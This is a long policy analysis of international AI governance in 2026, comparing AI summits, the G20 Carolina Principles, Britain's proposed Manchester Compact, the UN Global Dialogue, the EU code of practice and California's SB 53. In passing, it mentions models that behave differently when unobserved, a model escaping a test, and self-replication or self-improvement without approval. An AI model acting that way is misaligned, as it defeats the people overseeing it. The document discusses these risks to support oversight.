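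India's heavy reliance on investment from American companies will make it hard for its government to act as a counterweight to the United States. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have together pledged to invest $67.5 billion in the country, while the government set aside $1.1 billion for start-ups in AI and other advanced fields as the summit opened. Amnesty International said that AI in India contributes to mass surveillance, and called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. India can fairly claim to have changed what the summits discuss, but it has not yet accepted a rule that it wants other countries to follow.

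### France, the EU and Switzerland

France wanted to show that a country could build AI in the public interest without copying the United States or China, and to attract investment. In RUSI's account, the Paris summit was about "signalling commitment to accelerating AI" and adapting to the new politics in Washington, while the appetite for significant regulation had faded. France succeeded mainly in setting the agenda, since India kept the broader range of subjects a year later. Its claim to lead on conduct is weaker, because the Paris Statement was not binding and the French company Mistral had not kept the promise it made at the Seoul summit.

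The EU claims leadership through law, and is the only one of the seven that has clearly bound itself to the rules it recommends. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so it can change their conduct even if their own governments pass nothing. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Other legislatures have followed in part; South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, also sets stricter duties for high-impact uses. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's requirements, so a country deciding whether to copy the law might well wait to see what it ends up requiring.

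Switzerland offers a place to meet. Geneva hosts much of the UN system, and American and Chinese negotiators held trade talks there in May 2025. The Swiss government also has commercial aims. *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), a news item from the national export and investment agency, S-GE, offers a handbook for investors and says the government wants the summit to present the country as "a strong and dynamic research and innovation hub" and to stress international law and fundamental rights.

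A neutral host can more easily bring rivals together, but it will not lead anyone if it avoids every disputed subject. Switzerland has already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention and could bind itself by ratifying it before June 2027, at little diplomatic risk.

### The United States asks for sovereignty

The Trump administration presents the United States as the country that lets companies innovate and leaves other governments to make their own rules. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House is wary of any measure that might weaken American companies against Chinese ones.

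The United States has clearly influenced the language of AI policy. After Trump returned to office, the word "safety" disappeared from the names of the British and American institutes and then of the Network. The G20's September text is also full of American priorities. But other governments gave up very little by agreeing to it, because it asks each country to make its own policy. The EU can therefore keep the AI Act, and China can keep its censorship.

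American conduct does not match the claim very well either. The administration has pressed Britain over its digital services tax and online safety rules. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes its threat of 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Taxes and online safety are as much a matter of national sovereignty as AI policy. By late 2026, the United States had also intervened more directly in frontier AI than Britain, the country asking for stronger rules, through brief export controls on Anthropic's models and a rule on reporting incidents.

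### Britain's two claims

Burnham told reporters in September that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI", as Stanciuc reported. Britain makes two claims, which need different evidence. One is that it understands the technology better than most governments. The other is that its relations with Washington, Brussels and Beijing allow it to act as an honest broker.

The first claim is strong. Other countries copied Britain's summit and its institute, and testers abroad use the institute's software. In November the Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham was opening the institute's expertise to other countries. This could become the most useful part of the British offer, since few governments can test a frontier model themselves. The weakness is that the institute depends on American companies for early access to models, and a request from Washington interrupted that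 access in the autumn.

Britain is harder to accept as a neutral broker. In the UN speech that offered its services, Burnham called Britain "America's closest ally". He also used the speech to announce a British-American partnership on AI defence, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). The two governments are still negotiating a technology deal, which Kirkwood explains began as an informal memorandum covering joint AI research, exports of AI models and data centres, closer policy alignment and jointly developed AI standards. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. Chinese officials could fairly ask whether standards from London would be independent of the United States.

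A broker can be closer to one side than the other. The United States was much closer to Israel than to Egypt when it mediated between them at Camp David in 1978, and the talks succeeded. But the United States could offer both countries large amounts of aid and put pressure on its ally. Britain cannot do much of either. It can offer good drafting, technical advice and the chair of the G20, but these will help only if Washington and Beijing already want some kind of agreement.

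Ministers also disagree at home. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has struggled to settle how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Enikos adds that Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in the cabinet. Burnham also said it was "unthinkable" how much more important the issue had become in his four months in office, and some of his better-informed colleagues scorned the remark in their WhatsApp groups.

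### Two texts for the G20

G20 ministers agreed by consensus on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. The United States chaired the meeting. The 24 principles do not mention AI by name. They cover a new technology's path from the laboratory to the market and everyday use, and they favour private investment, faster permits and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out a product under supervision without meeting every rule.

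The longer *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), from the same day, does mention AI, but it concentrates on public services, skills, intellectual property, trade and supply chains. The word "safety" occurs once, in a sentence about comparing test data for products. Both texts call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions.

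Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact has no agreed text yet, but the Prime Minister's Office has published its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, because developers share what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
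- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December.

| | Carolina Principles | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status | G20 ministers agreed on them | Britain has proposed it |
| Subject | Emerging technologies in general | Frontier AI, especially AI that could improve itself |
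| Danger in view | Rules that slow down research and adoption | People losing control of AI |
| Who decides | Each country | Countries together |
| When to make new rules | When existing law leaves a gap | Now, through common standards |
| Information | Countries share knowledge voluntarily | Developers disclose risks and incidents |
| Testing | Trials that help bring products to market | Independent checks on how developers manage risk |
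| Benefits | Growth, jobs and better living standards | Science, medicine, jobs and growth |

The clearest conflict is over who sets AI policy. In New York, Burnham asked for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Twenty days earlier, the G20, which includes Britain, had called on each country to develop its own policies. An American negotiator will certainly bring this up.

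The two approaches also regulate AI at different points. Under the Carolina Principles, governments should apply each sector's rules to the use of a technology. This works well for a diagnostic tool, because a medical regulator already knows how to judge one, but badly for a company that uses AI inside its own laboratory to build a more capable model. No sector regulator is responsible for that, and the danger would come before anyone had sold a product.

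The ministerial statement also affirms that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumers can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it behaves differently when it detects that nobody is watching. They also have little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall on somebody else. Independent checks are meant to address such risks.

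But the Carolina Principles also give Britain several openings. They allow new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address, and AI that improves itself is a strong example. They support international standards that specify a result but not the method. A standard could, for instance, require that staff can always interrupt a model's work. The ministers also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which the Network and its British coordinator do.

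Countries can adopt common standards without giving up sovereignty. The banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis came from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose decisions have no legal force. Each country chose to put the rules into its own law. Britain could propose the same arrangement for AI and accurately describe it as consistent with the Carolina Principles.

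The American government has already accepted some disclosure and independent checks at home, through its reporting rule and the accord's plan for outside auditors. The remaining dispute is over whether other countries would learn what the reports and audits contain. One possible compromise would follow a convention that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The convention requires a state to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident could affect them. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it, and each kept control of its own reactors. A similar duty to notify other countries of serious AI incidents would give Britain much of its second guardrail without requiring American developers to get a foreign government's permission to release a model.

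The guardrail on human control will be harder to write because "AI does what we want" leaves open who "we" are. A Chinese official might read it as requiring models to respect the Communist Party's line, while an American official might read it as requiring them to obey their customers. The fourth guardrail has the same problem, because every government believes that its own uses of AI are for good. Britain would do better to define control narrowly, as the ability to notice what a system is doing and stop it, because even governments that disagree about almost everything else could want that.

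### Does a deal need both Washington and Beijing?

The summary of Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against the loss of control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. G20 members decide by consensus, so either country can block a text.

The United States and China are both critical to any norm on frontier AI, and each has a reason to refuse if the other stays out. An American government that made its companies stop for safety checks would worry that Chinese companies were catching up, and a Chinese government that did the same would worry about falling further behind.

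Few experts expected the two governments to solve this problem when Xi visited Washington in September. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. A former Trump administration official told Politico that "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (Goddard, 2026, *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was less pessimistic, noting that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the meeting's agenda. Trump has been inconsistent. Stanciuc reports that he called warnings about an existential threat a "HOAX", though Burnham notes that he had acknowledged some of the risks.

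Enikos reports that the obstacles Politico sees for Burnham's plan include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, divisions in his government, warnings from technology companies and a very tight timetable. China now has its own organisation, WAICO, to promote, and might ask for some recognition of it in return for supporting a British text. That would make the text harder for Washington to accept.

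Britain could instead work with other middle powers, meaning countries with some economic or technical strength but without the largest AI companies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and argues that Britain should help. However, middle powers cannot slow down AI research in California or Hangzhou by changing their own behaviour, whereas members of the land mine treaty, which spread without the United States, could stop making and laying mines themselves.

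How much this matters depends on the guardrail. An agreement on human control would mean little without both the United States and China, because most of the systems in question are there. Disclosure could begin with a smaller group of countries with large markets, which could require any company that sells AI there to report serious incidents to all of them. Independent checks could begin with Chinese models whose weights are public, but checks on American models before release need American cooperation. For the fourth guardrail, countries could start with their own hospitals, universities and police forces.

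Britain could ask the whole G20 for a short statement on human control and a duty to warn, and also work out detailed standards with the countries that are willing. The risk is that the United States and China accept the statement and ignore the standards, but the standards would still be available if either government changed its mind.

A crisis could cause such a change. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Both precedents above fit this view. The G20 acted on banks after the crash, and governments agreed to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. Burnham is trying to do the same before a comparable disaster, which makes his task harder than Brown's was. But if a serious AI incident does occur, governments will probably use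 whatever draft is ready, and Britain can prepare one.

### Can Britain ask for rules it has not passed?

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised one for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill again in September 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Critics can therefore say that he wants other countries to guarantee independent checks while his own institute cannot require a company to submit to one.

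The British government has good reason to want common rules before it commits itself, because Britain is a medium-sized market. A British law would reach few of the laboratories where self-improving AI might emerge. If Britain set its own test and other countries chose different ones, companies would have to satisfy all of them, and some might release their models later in Britain. Parliament might also have to rewrite the law as soon as the G20 agreed on something else.

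That reasoning applies least to Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Its parent company is American, but much of DeepMind's work happens under British jurisdiction, so Parliament could regulate one of the world's leading developers without waiting for anyone. Putting international principles first could also delay a domestic law indefinitely. If the G20 fails to agree, ministers can say the time is not right, and if it agrees on something vague, they can say Britain already complies.

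Some past cases support acting at home first. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, and it became a leading advocate of the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs worldwide nine years later. American companies had already borne some of the cost, so their government had good reason to want foreign competitors to bear it too. Gordon Brown had also begun a rescue of British banks before he asked the G20 to act.

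Britain does plan to pass one relevant bill, but it is narrow. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services, such as energy and water, report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers. A power company would have to tell the government about a serious attack carried out with AI, but the bill would not require the AI's developer to report that its model had escaped a test.

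Britain could close that gap with a short law while the G20 talks continue. The law could require developers that operate or sell in Britain to report serious incidents, and give the AI Security Institute the right to ask them for information. These measures would not set a technical standard that the G20 might later contradict, or require a company to show anyone an unreleased model against American orders. Burnham would then be asking other leaders to adopt rules that already applied in Britain.

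## Who takes part, and who is left out?

Nearly every government can now attend a meeting about AI governance, but only a few help test AI models. Of the four main forums, only the Network tests models, and it has ten members. China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States, is not a member, and Kenya is the only member from Africa. In July 2026 the United Nations opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 of its member states, but the first session produced only a general summary.

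### Who does what

| Forum | Who can attend | Who drafts | Who tests | Who only endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments, companies and others that the host invites | The host, with comments from guests | Nobody | Most governments; 89 countries endorsed the New Delhi text |
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Member institutes; much of the 2026 guidance came from an American draft | Members; all but the United States joined the two largest exercises | Nobody; outsiders can use the guidance but do not sign it |
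| G20 | 19 countries, the EU, the African Union and guests of the presidency | The presidency; members then agree by consensus | Nobody | Members with little part in the drafting; other countries have no say |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states, plus companies, researchers and civil society groups | Two co-chairs, who write a summary | Nobody | Nobody; states do not sign the summary |

A summit's guest list depends on the host, and there is no formal process for choosing the host. BAKOM (2026), the Swiss communications office, describes an informal process in which the previous, current and next hosts act as a kind of troika. A country that wants to host therefore has to persuade a very small group.

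The G20 has a fixed membership, but the country holding the presidency can still exclude a member from a summit. In November 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa, the only African country with a seat of its own, to the 2026 summit. The African Union also has a seat, but its 55 members have to agree on one position.

### China outside the Network

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, so it is willing to discuss AI with Western governments. Joining the Network would be harder, because the United States would probably oppose a Chinese application. The United States convened the founding meeting, and CAISI now gives countering authoritarian influence as one of its reasons for taking part.

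China has no exact counterpart to the British institute. During the week of the Paris summit, Chinese researchers introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It mainly represents China in exchanges with institutes abroad and leaves testing to its members. There is also a similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would first have to find out which of these organizations had the government's backing.

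Unofficial contacts partly fill the gap. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) is a study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It was led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher whom the Paris summit had disappointed. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. The study recommends a framework centred on the UN. It also criticises "export controls and technological blockades", a position that no American official could easily sign up to.

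Scientists have agreed on more in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a list of red lines. They agreed, for instance, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, ministers in Seoul described similar dangers, but China did not join their agreement, and its government has never accepted limits at a summit as strict as those the Chinese scientists signed.

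Such meetings keep specialists in contact, but the participants cannot share an unreleased model or commit a government to a testing method. Foreign institutes can already examine the many Chinese models with public weights, but they know much less about the models Chinese companies use internally. The Network could start by inviting Chinese evaluators to comment on its guidance. The guidance is public, so this would reveal no secrets, and members would learn whether people who test Chinese models consider the method sound.

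### One African member

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended the Bletchley summit, but only Kenya joined the Network, and it did so without a safety institute of its own. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated institute in Africa. Only 26.8% of the African states it measured had taken concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper calls for an African AI Safety Institute, an annual forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

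Many of the reported dangers of AI in Africa are political. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories and inflamed ethnic tensions. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Police in Uganda credit facial recognition with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the government will misuse it. An African AI safety institute could test whether a model refuses to write ethnic incitement in Amharic as reliably as in English, or whether it repeats the kind of rumours that led people to attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak.

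An institute could do much of this without any developer's permission, since ordinary users would encounter the same faults in models already on sale. It would still need money, though, and even Canada's fairly small institute has a budget of about C$10 million a year.

Independence would be harder to secure. Some of the dangers come from African governments, and an institute that depended on them might avoid studying police cameras, just as the British institute avoids studying bias. Placing it under the African Union would help only a little, because the same governments control the Union.

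### Civil society at Bletchley and in Paris

Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting. A few civil society groups attended, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. But more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. France opened its summit to far more people. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and more than 10,000 people took part in an online consultation beforehand.

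Groups working on security threats and company safety frameworks suited the Bletchley agenda but had worse access in Paris, where they had to present their work in hotels. Each host made room for groups that shared its concerns, so the number of participants is a poor guide to whom the host listened to. Civil society could not amend the declaration at either summit.

Company leaders gain access more easily. The heads of frontier AI companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

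### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, set up the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel. The mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, says that governments and others should use the Dialogue to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The aim is to help AI contribute to development and to close digital divides. Like the panel, the Dialogue covers only non-military AI. It meets once a year and cannot make rules.

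The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is 84% of UN members and nearly six times as many countries as at Bletchley, although a speaker for the EU called the session the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, gives 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, which may include people who registered but did not attend.

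The General Assembly's president chose co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia for the UN dialogue. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see this as an effort to shift attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent in more than any other group.

Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that founded the UN in 1945 (the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published the remark). The outcome was more modest. The co-chairs published a summary with four "areas of emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

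- AI has great promise for development, but countries must weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

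Few governments would object to any of this, and none of the four points contains a deadline, a threshold or a duty for developers.

Governments disagreed most clearly about human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, Türkiye, Japan and the "Group of 77 and China", which represents more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights in their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law.

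Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some forty countries that Switzerland chairs in 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He wanted human rights to be the firm basis of AI and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He also called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, as translated in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), and told the UN to set an example in its own practices.

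According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, the coalition has 41 member countries, about a fifth of the UN's membership. Speaking as a group within the larger forum allowed them to be more specific than the co-chairs, but the statement did not bind them. Japan is a member and still left human rights out of its own speech, so joining a group statement seems to commit a government to very little.

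Civil society groups outnumbered governments in Geneva but had few chances to talk to them directly, according to five coalitions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The coalitions also say that too few women and Indigenous Peoples were heard. They ask the UN to help participants from developing countries get visas, to confirm speakers properly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Visas could become a bigger problem when the Dialogue moves to New York in May 2027, because participants will need permission to enter from the US government, which has kept its distance from the process.

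The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, but none of the four points includes such a call. Civil society had submitted more written suggestions than any other group, yet its firmest demand did not appear in the main conclusions.

### Small groups and universal forums

Supporters of small groups think that governments able to test AI should start without waiting for everyone else. The dates support this view. In May 2024, leaders in Seoul announced that they wanted to create a network, and its members launched it six months later, having already completed a joint test. In September 2024, UN members agreed to hold a Dialogue, but they took eleven months to settle its terms and another ten to meet. By then the Network had run three exercises, and it completed its first guidance the month the Dialogue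 met.

A universal forum has a better claim to legitimacy, meaning that people accept its right to make rules even when they dislike a particular rule. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying in Geneva that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, also objects to leaving decisions to a handful of large economies.

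Earlier technology agreements partly support both sides. The Council of Europe completed a convention on cybercrime in 2001, and about eighty countries have joined, but Russia, China and India have not. India complained that it had no part in the drafting, though the three countries had other objections too. Russia campaigned for a UN treaty instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. On the other hand, the OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, including China, India and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. Countries sometimes accept rules they did not write, especially when the rules are voluntary.

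Wider membership has a less clear effect on what gets tested. Kenyan experts assessed answers in Kiswahili and wrote fraud tasks about a Kenyan payment service, which the other members could not have done as well. But the Network also tested Farsi and Telugu, although neither Iran nor India is a member. A small group can add languages if its staff speak them, but it may still lack people who know what counts as harmful elsewhere. Canadian testers, for example, judged answers in Hong Kong Cantonese by Canadian law. The risks tested changed even less than the languages. The exercises covered crime, privacy, fraud and hacking, but not election manipulation or state surveillance, which worry Segun and colleagues.

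At the UN, wider participation did affect what was discussed. Two of the Dialogue's four themes were the opportunities of AI and unequal access to it. According to EJIL: Talk!, access is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Wider access is needed because advanced chips and computing power are mostly in the United States and China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out.

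Aneja and Gupta are more critical, objecting that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself and seldom identifies which companies and governments cause harm. Domestic surveillance hardly came up. A forum that includes every government will always find it difficult to discuss what governments do to their own citizens, so wider attendance alone would not close the gap that Segun and colleagues see in AI safety work.

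Invitations alone would not let most countries take part in testing, either. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* ("International community calls for an inclusive AI governance system"; 王 and 陈, 2026) quotes Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, as saying that developing countries generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting. He added that China was helping them build it. This help also gives China a way to influence how they test.

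The Network could present its results at the Dialogue and ask the governments there which languages and harms to test next. South Korea could arrange this, because it belongs to the Network and will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue with Saint Kitts and Nevis.

### Forum shopping

With so many forums, a government can take an issue to the one most likely to favour its position, which political scientists call forum shopping. The United States did this in 2026. In February it voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, and in July it stayed "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue, in Aneja and Gupta's words. In September it chaired the G20 meeting where ministers agreed that countries should make their own technology policy. The United States has one of 193 votes at the UN, where developing countries have the majority, but in the G20 it led the drafting and could block any change it disliked.

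When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He said much the same in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), but his government still endorsed the declaration there. The Indian text contained no requests that the administration opposed, while the UN was setting up a permanent process that the United States could not control.

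China prefers the UN for similar reasons. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the Dialogue that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). CSIS reports that China sided with developing countries and warned against "a game of the club of wealthy nations". China has no seat in the G7 or the Network, but at the UN it can usually count on many developing countries for support. If the UN disappoints it, China can turn to the AI organisation it is setting up in Shanghai.

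Moving an issue to another forum can rescue it, as it did when the nuclear test ban went from a deadlocked conference to the General Assembly. But having many forums puts small countries at a disadvantage. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to all of them, while a ministry with two or three people working on AI has to choose, and may miss the meeting where the others settle something important. Advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition asked the UN to connect existing processes instead of creating parallel ones, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Geneva summit opens seven weeks later. If Switzerland circulated its draft declaration in New York, more than a hundred governments could comment on it while there was still time to change the text.

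## Have summit commitments turned into law or changed state conduct?

One promise from the AI summits has become law. In Seoul, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. The EU now expects a framework from developers of the most advanced models, California has required one since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. The summits gave lawmakers evidence and examples, but the idea did not originate there, and California had a bill on the subject before the Seoul summit. Ministers in Seoul also planned common thresholds for severe risk, but these have never appeared.

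### How to tell influence from coincidence

A law can resemble an earlier pledge without having been influenced by it. Timing is weak evidence of influence, because many other things also happened before the law. Similar wording is somewhat stronger evidence, though both texts may have drawn on a third. If the same people worked on both, they could have carried the idea from one to the other. A direct citation proves that the lawmakers or their advisers knew of the pledge, but they may have cited it to support a decision they had already made.

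The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to remain viable, from smoking-gun tests, which nearly settle the matter. Dates serve as a hoop test here, because the Seoul pledge cannot be the origin of a duty already drafted by May 2024. A lawmaker's statement that a clause came from the Seoul text would be a smoking gun, but the absence of one proves little, since drafters seldom record where they found their wording.

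### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act is binding but vague about what developers of the most powerful models must do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. In its safety chapter, companies commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". They must give the AI Office the full document but need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. The code is mainly about informing a regulator, unlike the Seoul pledge, which focused on informing the public.

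Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies can therefore be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaching the act, but not for breaching the code. Meta refused to sign. The act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

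By early December 2026, the office had held its powers for only four months. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts to support the office and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The EU had postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 but kept the original date for its rules on general-purpose models.

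The EU's AI Act itself came too early to draw on the Seoul pledge. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. It already required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce risks, report incidents and protect against hackers. Only the code of practice, which experts began drafting in autumn 2024, could have drawn on the pledge. The act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account but did not name any.

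There is better evidence of a link through people. Yoshua Bengio, whom governments at Bletchley had chosen to lead the international scientific report, also chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites Oxford researchers who compared the code with companies' published frameworks and found that the code largely matched them.

The code also kept the strictest part of the Seoul pledge. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for a framework, signed the code a few months later. If one of its models is powerful enough to fall under the safety rules, the AI Office can now ask Mistral for the framework, which no summit host obtained.

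### California's SB 53

California's law began with a failed bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, though he agreed with its aim. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote in a veto message quoted by the California State Assembly. He then asked a group of academics how the state should proceed.

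In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) mention the Seoul commitments by name when they discuss public transparency, safety practices and the protection of model weights, but add that existing approaches leave important gaps. They "build directly upon" Bengio's international report for their account of what AI can do and how it might cause harm. They also use its "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and too late, to argue for laws that make companies disclose more.

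In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, California Senator Scott Wiener announced that he had rewritten a narrower bill, SB 53, around the recommendations of the state's advisers, three weeks after the final version of their report came out. This is the best-documented route from a summit to a law. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report, California's advisers relied on it, and Wiener relied on the advisers. The declarations of the summits for which the scientific report was written barely reflect it.

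But the citations are better evidence that the summits influenced the reasons for the law than that they influenced its central duty. Three months before the Seoul summit, SB 1047 already contained a requirement to write a safety protocol. The bill came after the Bletchley summit, for which the British government had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, so the first summit may have had some influence.

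California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to a state legislative analysis, violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework, which carried no penalty under the Seoul pledge.

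The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the developers subject to the law's main duties. They have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk up to 0.005% of it for a violation in California and up to 3%, or $600 million, in the EU. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. The late changes that lowered it also removed risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries instead.

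SB 53 resembles the Seoul pledge in both its duties and its escape clauses. Both call for companies to explain their thresholds, their safeguards and how they protect model weights. Both let a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons, which SB 53 requires within 30 days. The Californian law would therefore also have let Anthropic drop its promise to pause. Under the Seoul text, companies were to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", and SB 53 likewise requires them only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS reports that a duty to hire such evaluators was added to the bill in July 2025 and removed before the final vote.

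No enforcement case has become public so far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes several basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The answers will determine whether a company can satisfy the law with a few general pages.

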